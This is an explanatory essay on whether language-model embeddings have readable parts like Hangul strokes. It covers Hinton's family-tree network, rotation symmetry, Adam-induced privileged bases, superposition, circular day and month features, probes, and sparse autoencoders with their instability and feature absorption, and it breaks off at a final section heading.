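A network trained only on pictures of letters might still learn their parts. Livezey and colleagues tested this with their Hangul Fonts Dataset, which has 391,020 images of syllable blocks. Each image is labeled with its letters, its layout and the basic shapes that make up the letters.

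They trained a separate network for each letter position in the block. Each had three hidden layers and was the best of 100 versions with different settings. On fonts not used in training, the networks were right 97% to 99% of the time, compared with 58% to 73% for a simple classifier working directly from the pixels.

The next step was to look for the labels in the networks' activations. The researchers trained another simple classifier for each property and adjusted its score for guessing:

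adjusted score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

A classifier that performs at chance scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. For a yes-or-no property where random guessing is right 50% of the time, an accuracy of 60% gives a score of (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.2.

In the network that named first consonants, the classifier could still identify the block's type of vowel layout with high accuracy. This makes sense because the vowel affects the consonant's shape. ㄱ is narrow in 가, where the vowel stands beside it, and wide in 고, where the vowel lies below. The classifier was less accurate at identifying whether the first consonant was single or double, even though Hangul marks a tense consonant by doubling the letter.

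The basic shapes were harder still, with scores often at or below chance in every network. The latest version of the paper, from 2021, adds a small exception in which the network for first consonants scored slightly above chance when a shape counted as the same whichever way it was turned. That is little help for reading Hangul, because ㅏ, ㅓ, ㅗ and ㅜ are one shape turned four ways and stand for four different vowels.

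Livezey and colleagues also trained networks without labels to compress and reconstruct each image. These networks showed only faint traces of the layout, and the information they retained about a block was spread over many units.

The negative result applies to small networks that process one block at a time. Most were *fully connected*, meaning that each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, and nothing in their design helped them recognise the same shape in a different place. The labels for basic shapes record only whether a shape is present, not where it is or how often it occurs. The classifier was simple and favoured using few units, so it could have missed shapes that the network represented in a more complicated way.

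The training task also did little to make the networks preserve the shapes that letters share. It treated ㄱ and ㅋ as two of 19 possible answers, as different from each other as ㄱ and ㅁ, and included no information about sound. Since every font contains all 11,172 blocks, every block in the test had already appeared in the training fonts. A network could therefore succeed by learning what each letter looks like as a whole, much as Byrne and Carroll's students did with their eight symbols. A harder test would leave some combinations of parts out of all the training images and check whether the network could still name them.

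## Why do the dimensions of a learned embedding not work like the strokes of a letter?

The networks that Livezey and colleagues trained could name letters without representing the shapes that the letters share. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) gave a small network a task in which shared properties were much more useful. He taught it the relationships in two invented families, one English and one Italian, and could then read some of its units almost like strokes.

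Each family has 12 members and the two trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", the network has to output the person or people who fit. Each of the 24 people has a separate input unit, so Colin's input is no more similar to his sister Charlotte's than to any Italian's. The network then represents each person with only six units, which play the same role as a token embedding.

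Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts in the two trees. After training, the first unit separated the English from the Italians, the second encoded a person's generation and the sixth encoded their branch of the family. The second unit had an intermediate level for the middle generation, although the training data contained no explicit mention of generations. In two runs from different random starting weights, the network got all four remaining facts right once and three right the other time. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, point out that most units did not distinguish nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart had very similar patterns, and what the network learned about one family tended to carry over to the other.

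Hinton gives a meaning for only three of the six units, but someone who knew those three could tell a good deal about a person from the numbers. The conditions were unusually favourable for interpretation. Nationality, generation and branch apply to everyone in the trees, and with 24 people Hinton could check each unit against every person. To make the result easier to interpret, he also shrank every weight by 0.2% after each adjustment, so that weights that did little to reduce errors would fade.

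Most importantly, each unit squeezed its input into a value between 0 and 1. This step acts on each unit separately, so a unit can't be swapped for a mixture of several units. Large language models apply no such step to the individual numbers in a token embedding.

### Rotating the numbers

Let E be the embedding table, with one row for each token, and let W be the weights that the next step multiplies each row by. Take any matrix R that has an inverse, R⁻¹, which undoes it. Replace E with ER and W with R⁻¹W:

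(ER)(R⁻¹W) = E(RR⁻¹)W = EW

The output is the same for every token, but all the numbers in the embedding table have changed.

A rotation is the easiest case to picture. Suppose that an embedding has two numbers, one for being an animal and one for being found at sea. The rotation below turns (x, y) into (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y):

| | Animal | Sea | First number after rotation | Second number after rotation |
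|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 5 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| whale | 5 | 5 | −1 | 7 |
| ship | 0 | 5 | −4 | 3 |

If the next step depends on whether something is an animal, it can use the first number before the rotation. Afterwards, it has to add 0.6 times the first number to 0.8 times the second. For the whale this gives −0.6 + 5.6 = 5, and for the ship −2.4 + 2.4 = 0, the same values as before. The rotation removes no information, but the numbers in the new first column, 3, −1 and −4, don't correspond to any property.

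*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that there is no reason to expect any single dimension of a word embedding to mean more than any other direction in the space.

Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it does not affect cosine similarity, but other choices of R can. For example, doubling every "sea" number and halving the weight applied to it would also leave the output unchanged, but the similarity between "dog" and "whale" would fall from 0.71 to 0.45. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) explains that in word2vec, R can be any invertible matrix without changing the model's fit to its training text, as long as the vectors for the surrounding words change to compensate. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, warn that one set of embeddings may therefore score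 higher than another on a test largely because of which equivalent version each training run happened to produce.

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can still rotate their vectors but have less freedom to stretch them, because they repeatedly rescale each vector to a standard size.

### Which axes are special in a transformer

The argument works only if every step that uses the embedding starts by multiplying it by a matrix. A transformer nearly meets this condition. The token embedding starts the *residual stream*, a running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Layers read and add through matrices, so one could rotate the whole stream and adjust those matrices to match.

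The symmetry breaks inside the layers. Part of each layer applies a function such as ReLU to each number separately. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (3, −1) into (3, 0), and rotating the vector first would give a different result. Single positions are therefore special there, as they were in Hinton's network, though they still often respond to several unrelated things. The usual method of rescaling the stream also breaks the symmetry slightly, because it subtracts the vector's average from each number.

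Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that some positions in the stream itself stand out, although none should. In a typical layer of a model with 200 million parameters, between 20 and 60 of the stream's 1,280 positions sometimes held extreme values.

They checked this using *kurtosis*, a measure of how often very large values occur, which doesn't require choosing a cut-off for "extreme". If every component pointed in a random direction, the numbers in an activation would follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers rotated the same activations at random, so the extreme values did line up with particular positions.

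The researchers then looked for the cause of the extreme values. Rescaling the stream in a way that treats all directions alike did not remove them. Rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic were also an unlikely cause, because rotating the trained model barely changed its performance. Models trained with random rotations between the layers and the stream learned just as well, and their streams had no special positions. That left Adam, the usual method of adjusting weights in training, as the most likely cause. Adam sets the size of each weight's adjustment from that weight's own history, so its adjustments depend on which axes the weights are stored in.

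Later experiments support this explanation. The LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports that a small model trained with a simpler method had no special positions. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) kept Adam but computed its histories along rotated axes, which nearly eliminated the extreme values.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows how the effect arises. Adam squares each number in the *gradient*, the list of changes that would reduce the error, and squaring numbers before a rotation gives a different result from squaring them afterwards. Singh trained copies of a transformer that computed the same function at the start but had some of their attention weights rotated. The copies stayed equivalent under plain gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam. By the end of training, the matrices that the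 rotation should have left unchanged differed by 56%.

Adam is not the only factor, since *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) describes changes to a transformer's design that greatly reduce the extreme values while still using Adam. *S2D* (2026) reviews the evidence and attributes the size of these values mainly to the training method, not to anything the model needs. Whatever the cause, the axes that training favours are not necessarily ones that people can read. Some of the extreme values occur in the same positions whatever the input is, and a stroke that appeared in every letter would not help a reader tell the sounds apart.

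### More components than positions

In the example, a reader can recover "animal" and "sea" by reversing the rotation, because there are two properties and two positions. If a model stores more properties than it has positions, no rotation can give each property its own position, so some have to share.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, note that language models have to represent more than 50,000 tokens, as well as more abstract concepts, in a few thousand dimensions at most. The models fit these in through superposition, which causes some overlap between directions.

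The smallest useful example has three components in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart:

- A: (1, 0)
- B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- C: (−0.5, −0.87)

We can measure how much of a component a vector contains by multiplying the vector by the component's direction, position by position, and adding up the results. If only A is active, the vector is (1, 0) and the reading for A is 1. The reading for B is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and the reading for C is also −0.5. These two readings are *interference*, because they are nonzero even though B and C are inactive. A threshold at zero, such as ReLU, changes them to 0 and leaves the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0.

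The method becomes inaccurate when several components are active together. A and B add up to (0.5, 0.87), which gives readings of 0.5, 0.5 and −1. After the threshold, the right two components remain, but at half their true strength. If all three are active, they add up to (0, 0), the same result as when none are active.

Superposition therefore suits components that are rarely active. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five components into two numbers and then recover them. When the components were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each component was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Everyone in Hinton's family trees has a generation, but few words relate to whales, so superposition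 is much more useful in a language model than it would have been in Hinton's network.

A larger space makes the interference weaker. According to a formula that Liu and colleagues use, if n directions share m dimensions, the largest overlap between any two of them is at least

√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

This gives 0.5 for three directions in two dimensions, as in the example, and about 0.02 for 50,000 directions in 2,048 dimensions. One overlap that small is easy to filter out, but many can add up when a lot of components are active.

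Overlap can also reflect related meanings, rather than only adding noise. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained networks to compress lists of words that occur together in internet text. Unlike the components in the pentagon experiment, these words are correlated, and the networks could arrange them in clusters with related meanings. The clusters help a reader who compares whole vectors, but they don't give each meaning its own position.

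Strokes on a page, by contrast, stay separate. In ㅋ, the added stroke has its own place inside ㄱ, and a reader can see both. When A and B combine to make (0.5, 0.87), neither number belongs to A or to B, and the result is the exact opposite of C. The closest equivalent in writing would be to print all the strokes on top of one another in inks that could cancel out. A reader with a list of the directions could still calculate which parts were present, and sparse autoencoders are one way to look for such a list.

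### Properties that lie on a curve

Some properties do not fit along a single direction at all. If Monday is 1 and Sunday is 7, the two days are six steps apart, although they are next to each other in the week. A circle solves this by placing day k at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

With Monday as day 0, Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Someone who looked only at the first number could not tell Tuesday from Sunday.

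Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that days and months lie on circles in the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. To test whether models use these circles, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Llama answered 143 of 144 questions about months correctly, but only 29 of 49 about days. They then moved the activation's position on the circle to a different day or month and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In the early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation did.

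Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) also found a circle for months in fixed embeddings, using simple word embeddings trained on Wikipedia (*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*). They explain it by how often words occur together. For any two months, this depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and they proved that such a pattern produces a circle. The circle remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words also vary with the time of year.

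It is less clear what models do with the circles. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August. The model has a circle of months, but it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, instead of moving around the circle. This is compatible with the earlier experiment, since a model could use the circle to identify the starting month and do the addition elsewhere. But anyone who saw the circle and concluded that the model counts around it would have a readable but unfaithful explanation.

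It is also doubtful whether the points between the days on the circle represent times in between. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" lay slightly closer to Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same kind of shift in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times caused shifts of at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size.

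Gupta and colleagues also had the model complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving Wednesday halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along a separate early–late direction changed it by one to two hours. The days seem to work more like seven separate symbols arranged in a circle than like points on a clock face. The result may not extend to continuous properties such as colour.

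Some researchers doubt that the circles are basic components. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) took twelve month-related components from a sparse autoencoder, each with a single direction, and obtained a circle using only how strongly they tended to be active together. If the circles generally arise this way, a list of single directions could still describe them, but a reader would need a dozen entries to see one simple pattern.

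Curved arrangements can be spheres as well as circles. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports that several large models represent stars and other objects by their positions on the sphere of the night sky. The typical error was between 12 and 21 degrees in six of the seven models.

A script could represent a circular property with a mark rotated to a different angle for each value, much like the curves in Bell's Visible Speech. A reader could see that angle directly, but to find it in an embedding they would first have to find the two directions that define the circle.

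### The same word in different sentences

A Korean letter looks much the same wherever it appears, and a token's embedding is the same in every sentence, but the activations it produces vary with the sentence.

Gupta and colleagues measured the change on 32,799 web page excerpts, each 16 tokens long and ending in a day of the week. They located each day's activation in the plane of the circle. Activations for the same day were typically 0.65 of the circle's radius from their average position, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. Someone who saw a single point could easily assign it to the wrong day.

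The researchers then replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations, which reduced the typical distance to 0.23. The earlier words had mostly shifted all seven activations together, without changing how they were arranged. The differences between days are therefore much more stable than the activations, but a reader who meets a word in a single sentence doesn't have the other six versions to compare it with.

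Token embeddings avoid this problem, but they cannot show which meaning a word such as "bank" has in a particular sentence. Hinton noted in 1986 that a system cannot get the meaning of such a word from its form alone, because the meaning depends on the rest of the phrase. A symbol drawn from an activation could distinguish the meanings, but readers would have to recognise it in a slightly different form every time.

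### Parts for readers and parts for prediction

None of the six units that represented people in Hinton's network showed a person's sex. He thought this was probably because each of the 12 relationships already determines the sex of the answer. An aunt is a woman whether she is Colin's or Charlotte's, so knowing Colin's sex would not help the network find his aunt. One of the units for relationships did represent the sex of the person to be named, because that was useful. Anyone inventing a script for the names of these 24 people would probably have included a mark for sex, because readers would want to know.

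Hangul's designers also had readers in mind, and if Lee is right about ㅍ, they broke their own stroke rule to help them. Language models learn mainly by predicting text, and every rotation of an embedding table, with matching changes to the rest of the model, gives the same predictions. Training on prediction alone therefore does not favour the rotation that people would find easiest to read. Researchers can add training goals that favour readable embeddings, much as Hinton shrank his network's weights to make them easier to interpret.

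Related tokens can share a direction even when their individual positions are not readable. In the rotated table, "dog" is (3, 4) and "whale" is (−1, 7), so neither number matches, but both score 5 along the direction (0.6, 0.8), while "ship" scores 0. The same direction can recur in thousands of tokens, as the stroke for aspiration recurs in several Korean letters. The directions that Kozlowski and colleagues found for scales such as *kind–cruel* are shared in this way. Someone who knows such a direction can use it to judge a token they have never examined, but they have to calculate the score, whereas a reader of Hangul can see the stroke.

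## Can shared components be recovered from an embedding after training?

Researchers have to find a direction before they can score tokens along it, and methods for finding one differ in how much the researcher must know in advance. Vector arithmetic needs pairs of words that differ in a single property, and a probe needs labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder needs only a large number of vectors, but someone then has to work out what its components mean.

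### Arithmetic on word pairs

If "man" and "woman" differ only in gender, subtracting one vector from the other should leave a gender component. Adding that component to "king" should then lead to "queen":

king − man + woman ≈ queen

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) cites earlier theoretical arguments that simple word embeddings must form this pattern if properties such as gender control which words occur together.

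However, the usual test of the pattern is too generous. Suppose that "man" is (1, 2), "woman" is (1, 1), "king" is (6, 2) and "queen" is (5, −1). Then "king" − "man" + "woman" is (6, 1). The nearest word is "king", at a distance of 1, while "queen" is 2.2 away. But the test excludes the three words in the question as possible answers, so the example counts as a success. An embedding could even pass the test with no gender component. If "man" and "woman" had identical vectors, the sum would be "king", and the nearest permitted word might well be "queen".

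The two words in a pair also differ in other ways. For example, "man" can mean people in general, but "woman" can't. Averaging over several pairs, as Kozlowski and colleagues did for their scales, cancels some of these differences. But the method still depends on contrasts, and many properties, such as being an animal, have no natural opposite.

### Probes

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to detect a property in a model's vectors. It computes

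score = w · x + b

where x is the vector, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. A positive score means that the property is present. The weights define a direction, and the property doesn't need an opposite, only examples with and without it.

Probes often work well. In *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025) trained probes to identify parts of speech from the token vectors of three models. For one model, a linear probe reached an accuracy of 0.89 and a more flexible one reached 0.94.

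A high score can reflect what the probe learned more than what the model represents. A flexible probe might memorise that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb. A *control task* checks for this by giving each word an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word appears. If the probe learns these labels almost as well as the real ones, it is probably memorising words. Tehenan and colleagues used shuffled inputs and random guesses as baselines, and both stayed near chance. These baselines are a weaker check because shuffling also removes the consistent link between word and label that a probe could memorise.

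Even a probe that passes a control task shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers intervene. If w has length 1, they can remove its direction from a vector by computing

x′ = x − (x · w)w

In the rotated table of dogs, whales and ships, the direction for "animal" was (0.6, 0.8), and "whale" was (−1, 7), with a score of 5. Subtracting 5 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (−4, 3), which is the vector for "ship". A model that relies on this direction should stop treating the whale as an animal. If its answers stay the same, it either ignores the direction or has the same information somewhere else. If they change, the researcher should also remove a random direction, to check that the change isn't just the result of damaging the vector.

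### Sparse autoencoders

Word pairs and probes find only what the researcher looks for. A sparse autoencoder tries to find all the components at once, by rewriting each vector as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Each dᵢ is the direction of one component, and fᵢ ≥ 0 is its strength in this vector. The vector b is the same for every input. The directions form the *dictionary*, which usually has far more directions than the vectors have positions, to allow for superposition. Only a few strengths are above zero for any one vector.

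The network has two halves. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and, in the simplest version, replaces negative results with zero. This gives the strengths. The decoder multiplies each strength by its direction and adds everything up to produce x̂, the reconstruction. Training adjusts both halves to reduce

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength, which pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Researchers fix the length of every direction at 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a hard limit. *TopK* autoencoders, for example, keep the k largest strengths and set the rest to zero.

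Dog, whale and ship make a small example, with b set to zero. Suppose that the dictionary contains (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6):

| | Vector | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (3, 4) | 5 | 0 |
| whale | (−1, 7) | 5 | 5 |
| ship | (−4, 3) | 0 | 5 |

The reconstruction is perfect. "Dog" and "whale" share the first component. Once a person knew that the first column meant "animal" and the second "sea", they could read the table of strengths much as they read strokes.

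Training does not name the components. To label one, researchers usually collect the passages in which it is most active and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. They can then check whether the description predicts where else the component is active. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this check with 100 passages that activated each component and 100 that did not. The average score across about 32,000 components was 0.72 out of 1.

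Most of this research uses activations, not token embeddings. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on GPT-2 Small's activations, which have 768 numbers each, using 300 million tokens of text. The dictionaries had between 768 and 98,304 components, with only about 35 to 44 active at a time.

### Splitting Einstein

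Leask and colleagues then asked whether the components themselves had parts. They took the 49,152 directions in one of their dictionaries, treated them as data, and trained a second sparse autoencoder on them. It had 2,304 smaller components and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. A component for Albert Einstein came apart into these pieces:

- science and scientists
- famous people
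- space and astronomy
- German
- electricity
- words starting with a capital E

One for rugby included sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. This is among the closest things to letters made of strokes that researchers have found inside language models. "German" is meant to contribute the same thing wherever it appears, unlike Wilkins's consonants, which changed their meaning from one genus to the next. The mixture of meaning and spelling also resembles the parts of a Chinese character.

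The pieces describe the components only roughly, though, accounting for 55% of the variation among the directions. To test the labels, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of the pieces and asked which of five components they came from. Its answers were correct 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the four wrong options were chosen at random, which made the test much easier than if they had been similar to the right one, such as other German physicists when the answer was Einstein.

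The 49,152 directions are about as numerous as the rows of a small token embedding table, so the table's size would not prevent someone from trying the same method on it.

### Categories and their members

Another line of work looks for parts that build on one another. Nava and Wyart describe a proposal by Park and colleagues in which a specific concept keeps the vector of the general one and adds a refinement at right angles to it. With three numbers, it might look like this:

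- animal: (4, 0, 0)
- bird: (4, 3, 0)
- fish: (4, −3, 0)
- owl: (4, 3, 2)

Everything with a 4 in the first position is an animal, and the second number separates birds from fish. Steering the model from "bird" to "fish" should change the kind of animal without affecting whether it is an animal. Hangul's series ㄴ, ㄷ, ㅌ builds up in a similar way. According to the summary in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), Park and colleagues also represent a category with several members as the shape whose corners are the members' vectors, which for three members would typically be a triangle.

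Nava and Wyart show that a model can end up with roughly this arrangement without a special mechanism for hierarchies. They used WordNet, a database that records relations such as "an owl is a bird", and found that words closer together in its tree of relations tend to occur together more often. They prove that if this tendency depends only on distance in the tree and falls steadily as distance grows, the main directions of variation in simple word embeddings first separate the large branches, such as plants and animals, and then progressively smaller ones. They found this pattern in word2vec and in the vectors that Google's Gemma 2B uses to score possible next tokens.

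In the proof's idealised case, splits at the same level, such as bird against fish and flower against tree, are equally prominent. The mathematics then determines the plane that contains the two directions, but not the directions themselves, so a researcher looking for an alphabet of separate parts may find a mixture of both. The tests also left out words with several meanings and concentrated on trees with two branches at every fork.

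Concepts that belong in several places are hard to fit into a tree, as Wilkins found with the whale. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) instead describes concepts by attributes, each with its own direction, and treats one concept as a kind of another if the first scores highly on the second's attributes. Using these attributes to find what "dog" and "wolf" have in common produced "predator".

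### Dictionaries of different sizes

Every reader of Hangul learns the same basic shapes, but a dictionary of components depends on choices unrelated to the language model, such as the number of components it contains.

Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 components. In the larger one, 657 components had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every component in the smaller one. One of these represented the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding such components to the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstructions, so it had been missing information. The larger dictionary's other components mostly covered information that the smaller one already had, but divided it differently.

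A larger dictionary may combine concepts instead of dividing them more finely. Three colours and three shapes can be represented with six components, and a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with room for nine can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The training loss favours this because it is lower when fewer components are active. The result is more like a syllabary, with a sign for each combination, than like an alphabet. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives the correct list of components, and recommend choosing a size to suit the task.

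### Different random seeds

Training starts from random numbers, which are set by a *seed*. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their seed, and matched up their components. They counted a component as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction both gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The runs shared only 30% of their 131,000 components for Llama 3 8B, and 42% of their 32,000 components for the much smaller Pythia 160M. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the components in a typical run appeared in none of the others.

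Many of these unshared components had good labels, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A component can therefore make sense to a person and still not appear in the next run.

An earlier paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), found that its results held across two random seeds. Paulo and Belrose attribute such findings partly to smaller dictionaries and an older design. In their tests, autoencoders trained with a penalty on total activation strength agreed more often across seeds than TopK autoencoders. The overlap between seeds also increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries.

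Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues give the most detailed reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 components, and calculated how often each component reappeared. The average was about 75%, with most components recurring in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. This average is not directly comparable with the 30% figure because the model and dictionary were smaller and the matching used only decoder directions.

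Unstable components, those that rarely reappeared, also mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable components as stable ones, because the unstable ones were active less often, but removing them still did much less damage to the reconstructions and the model's predictions. Unstable components tended to respond to fragments of spelling, while stable ones tended to respond to phrases and broader meanings. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of the labels for unstable components and 11% of those for stable ones.

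The unstable components changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of the space. This is the rotation problem again, since two runs can find the same plane and choose different axes within it. Gerasimov and colleagues reduced the problem by pooling components from several runs, removing near-duplicates and building a new dictionary from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary. A pooled dictionary is a better candidate for a shared alphabet, but the model does not necessarily use every component that recurs across runs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also argues that dictionaries with similar performance can have different contents.

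### Components with holes

Adding one more direction to the dictionary for dog, whale and ship causes a different problem. Suppose the new direction is (−0.14, 0.99), which points at "whale". "Whale" then needs only this component, at a strength of 7.07, instead of two components at strengths of 5 each. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the total strength over the three words falls from 20 to 17.07. The encoder can turn off the "animal" component for "whale" by subtracting the sea score from the animal score, which gives 5 for "dog" and 0 for "whale". Someone who labelled the component "animal" after looking at dogs, cats and horses would have no reason to suspect that it is inactive for whales.

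Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found such gaps in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. They call the effect *feature absorption*. They tested for a token's first letter, which has the advantage of a clear right answer.

In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a component seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", where a component specific to that word was active instead. The "short" component's direction had a similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for S, about a fifth of the main component's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Switching it off severely damaged the model's ability to name the first letter. When the probe's direction was first removed from the component, switching it off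 no longer had a significant effect. The model was evidently using the S direction, which the dictionary had included in the component for "short".

For the letter L, one component responded to tokens starting with a lowercase l and another to tokens starting with a capital L. This problem, known as *feature splitting*, is milder than absorption because a reader can learn both components. With absorption, a reader can't predict from a component's label which words it has lost. None of the autoencoders identified first letters as well as an ordinary linear probe did.

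Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in a simple case where one property occurs only together with another. The properties in their simulation had separate directions and were rarely active, as the method assumes. The autoencoder recovered them perfectly when they occurred independently, but not when one implied another. A vocabulary is full of such implications; for example, every whale is an animal.

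The best-known fix is the *Matryoshka* autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained the first 2,048 components to reconstruct each activation as well as they could on their own, and likewise the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. If "animal" and "sea" had to reconstruct "whale" without any later components, "animal" would have to stay active for whales even if a later component also represented them.

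With about 40 components active at a time, the rate of absorption fell from 0.49 for a standard design to 0.05, and each first letter took one component on average instead of three. The drawbacks were modest, with reconstructions accounting for 70% of the variation in the activations instead of 72% and training taking about 50% longer. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee the same components in every run.

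A dictionary can also err in the opposite direction, keeping "fruit" and losing the difference between apples and pears. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption too, and calculate when it pays. In their model, each member of a family has the family's direction plus a part of its own with length α. The members' own parts are at right angles to one another. If k members are active and each active component costs λ, coding every member separately costs λk and leaves no error. Coding only the family costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The family alone is cheaper when

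λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

If α² is 0.25, the threshold is 0.5 for two active members and about 0.31 for five, so differences are easier to lose when many members of a family appear together. The formula matched a direct comparison of loss values to within 15% in all 30 simulated settings, and it matched trained autoencoders in 12 of 16. In Pythia 160M, a related measure followed the predicted order in families not used to develop it. This measure replaced the one originally planned, which turned out to depend mostly on family size, so the result for real models is less secure than the one for simulations.

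### Comparisons with random dictionaries

A dictionary that contains the model's real components should do much better than one made largely of random directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. One baseline fixed the decoder's directions at random values. Another let them move, but only while their similarity to the random starting point stayed at or above 0.8. A third fixed the encoder.

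| Test | Baselines | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of components | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting properties with few components | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing specific facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The baselines were only partly random. At a similarity of 0.8, 36% of a direction's squared length can come from training, and in two of the three baselines the encoder could learn freely. Trained autoencoders may therefore still learn something, but the results show that a convincing label and a good benchmark score are poor evidence that a component is one of the model's own.

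Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial 100-dimensional data from 3,200 known components, most of them rare. Four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true components, almost all of them common, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every component was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another design recovered only three of the 3,200. Missing the rare components would be a serious problem for a script, because most words in a vocabulary are uncommon.

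### Groups of neurons

One alternative is to look inside the layers, where the model's own axes are special. Researchers call a single position there a *neuron*. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, looked for groups of neurons that tend to be active together. They put the neuron activations for many tokens into a table A and approximated it as

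A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a component made from a limited set of neurons. Y gives each component's strength for each token, and these strengths cannot be negative. Anyone labeling a component can look up in Y which tokens it came from.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2, these components were about as good as those of public sparse autoencoders at detecting the concepts in their labels, and better at steering the model's text towards those concepts. They also steered better than a simple baseline, which subtracts the average activation without a concept from the average with it. Each steering score is the component's best result from 14 combinations of strength and sign.

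The components for the days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each also had neurons specific to its day. Applying the method again to its own components combined the JavaScript and Python components into a programming component. The neuron groups therefore have something like the shared and distinguishing parts of ㄱ and ㅋ, and each part belongs to identifiable neurons, unlike a direction in a rotated space. But the groups describe what a layer does with a token in context, not the token's embedding.

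### What theory can guarantee

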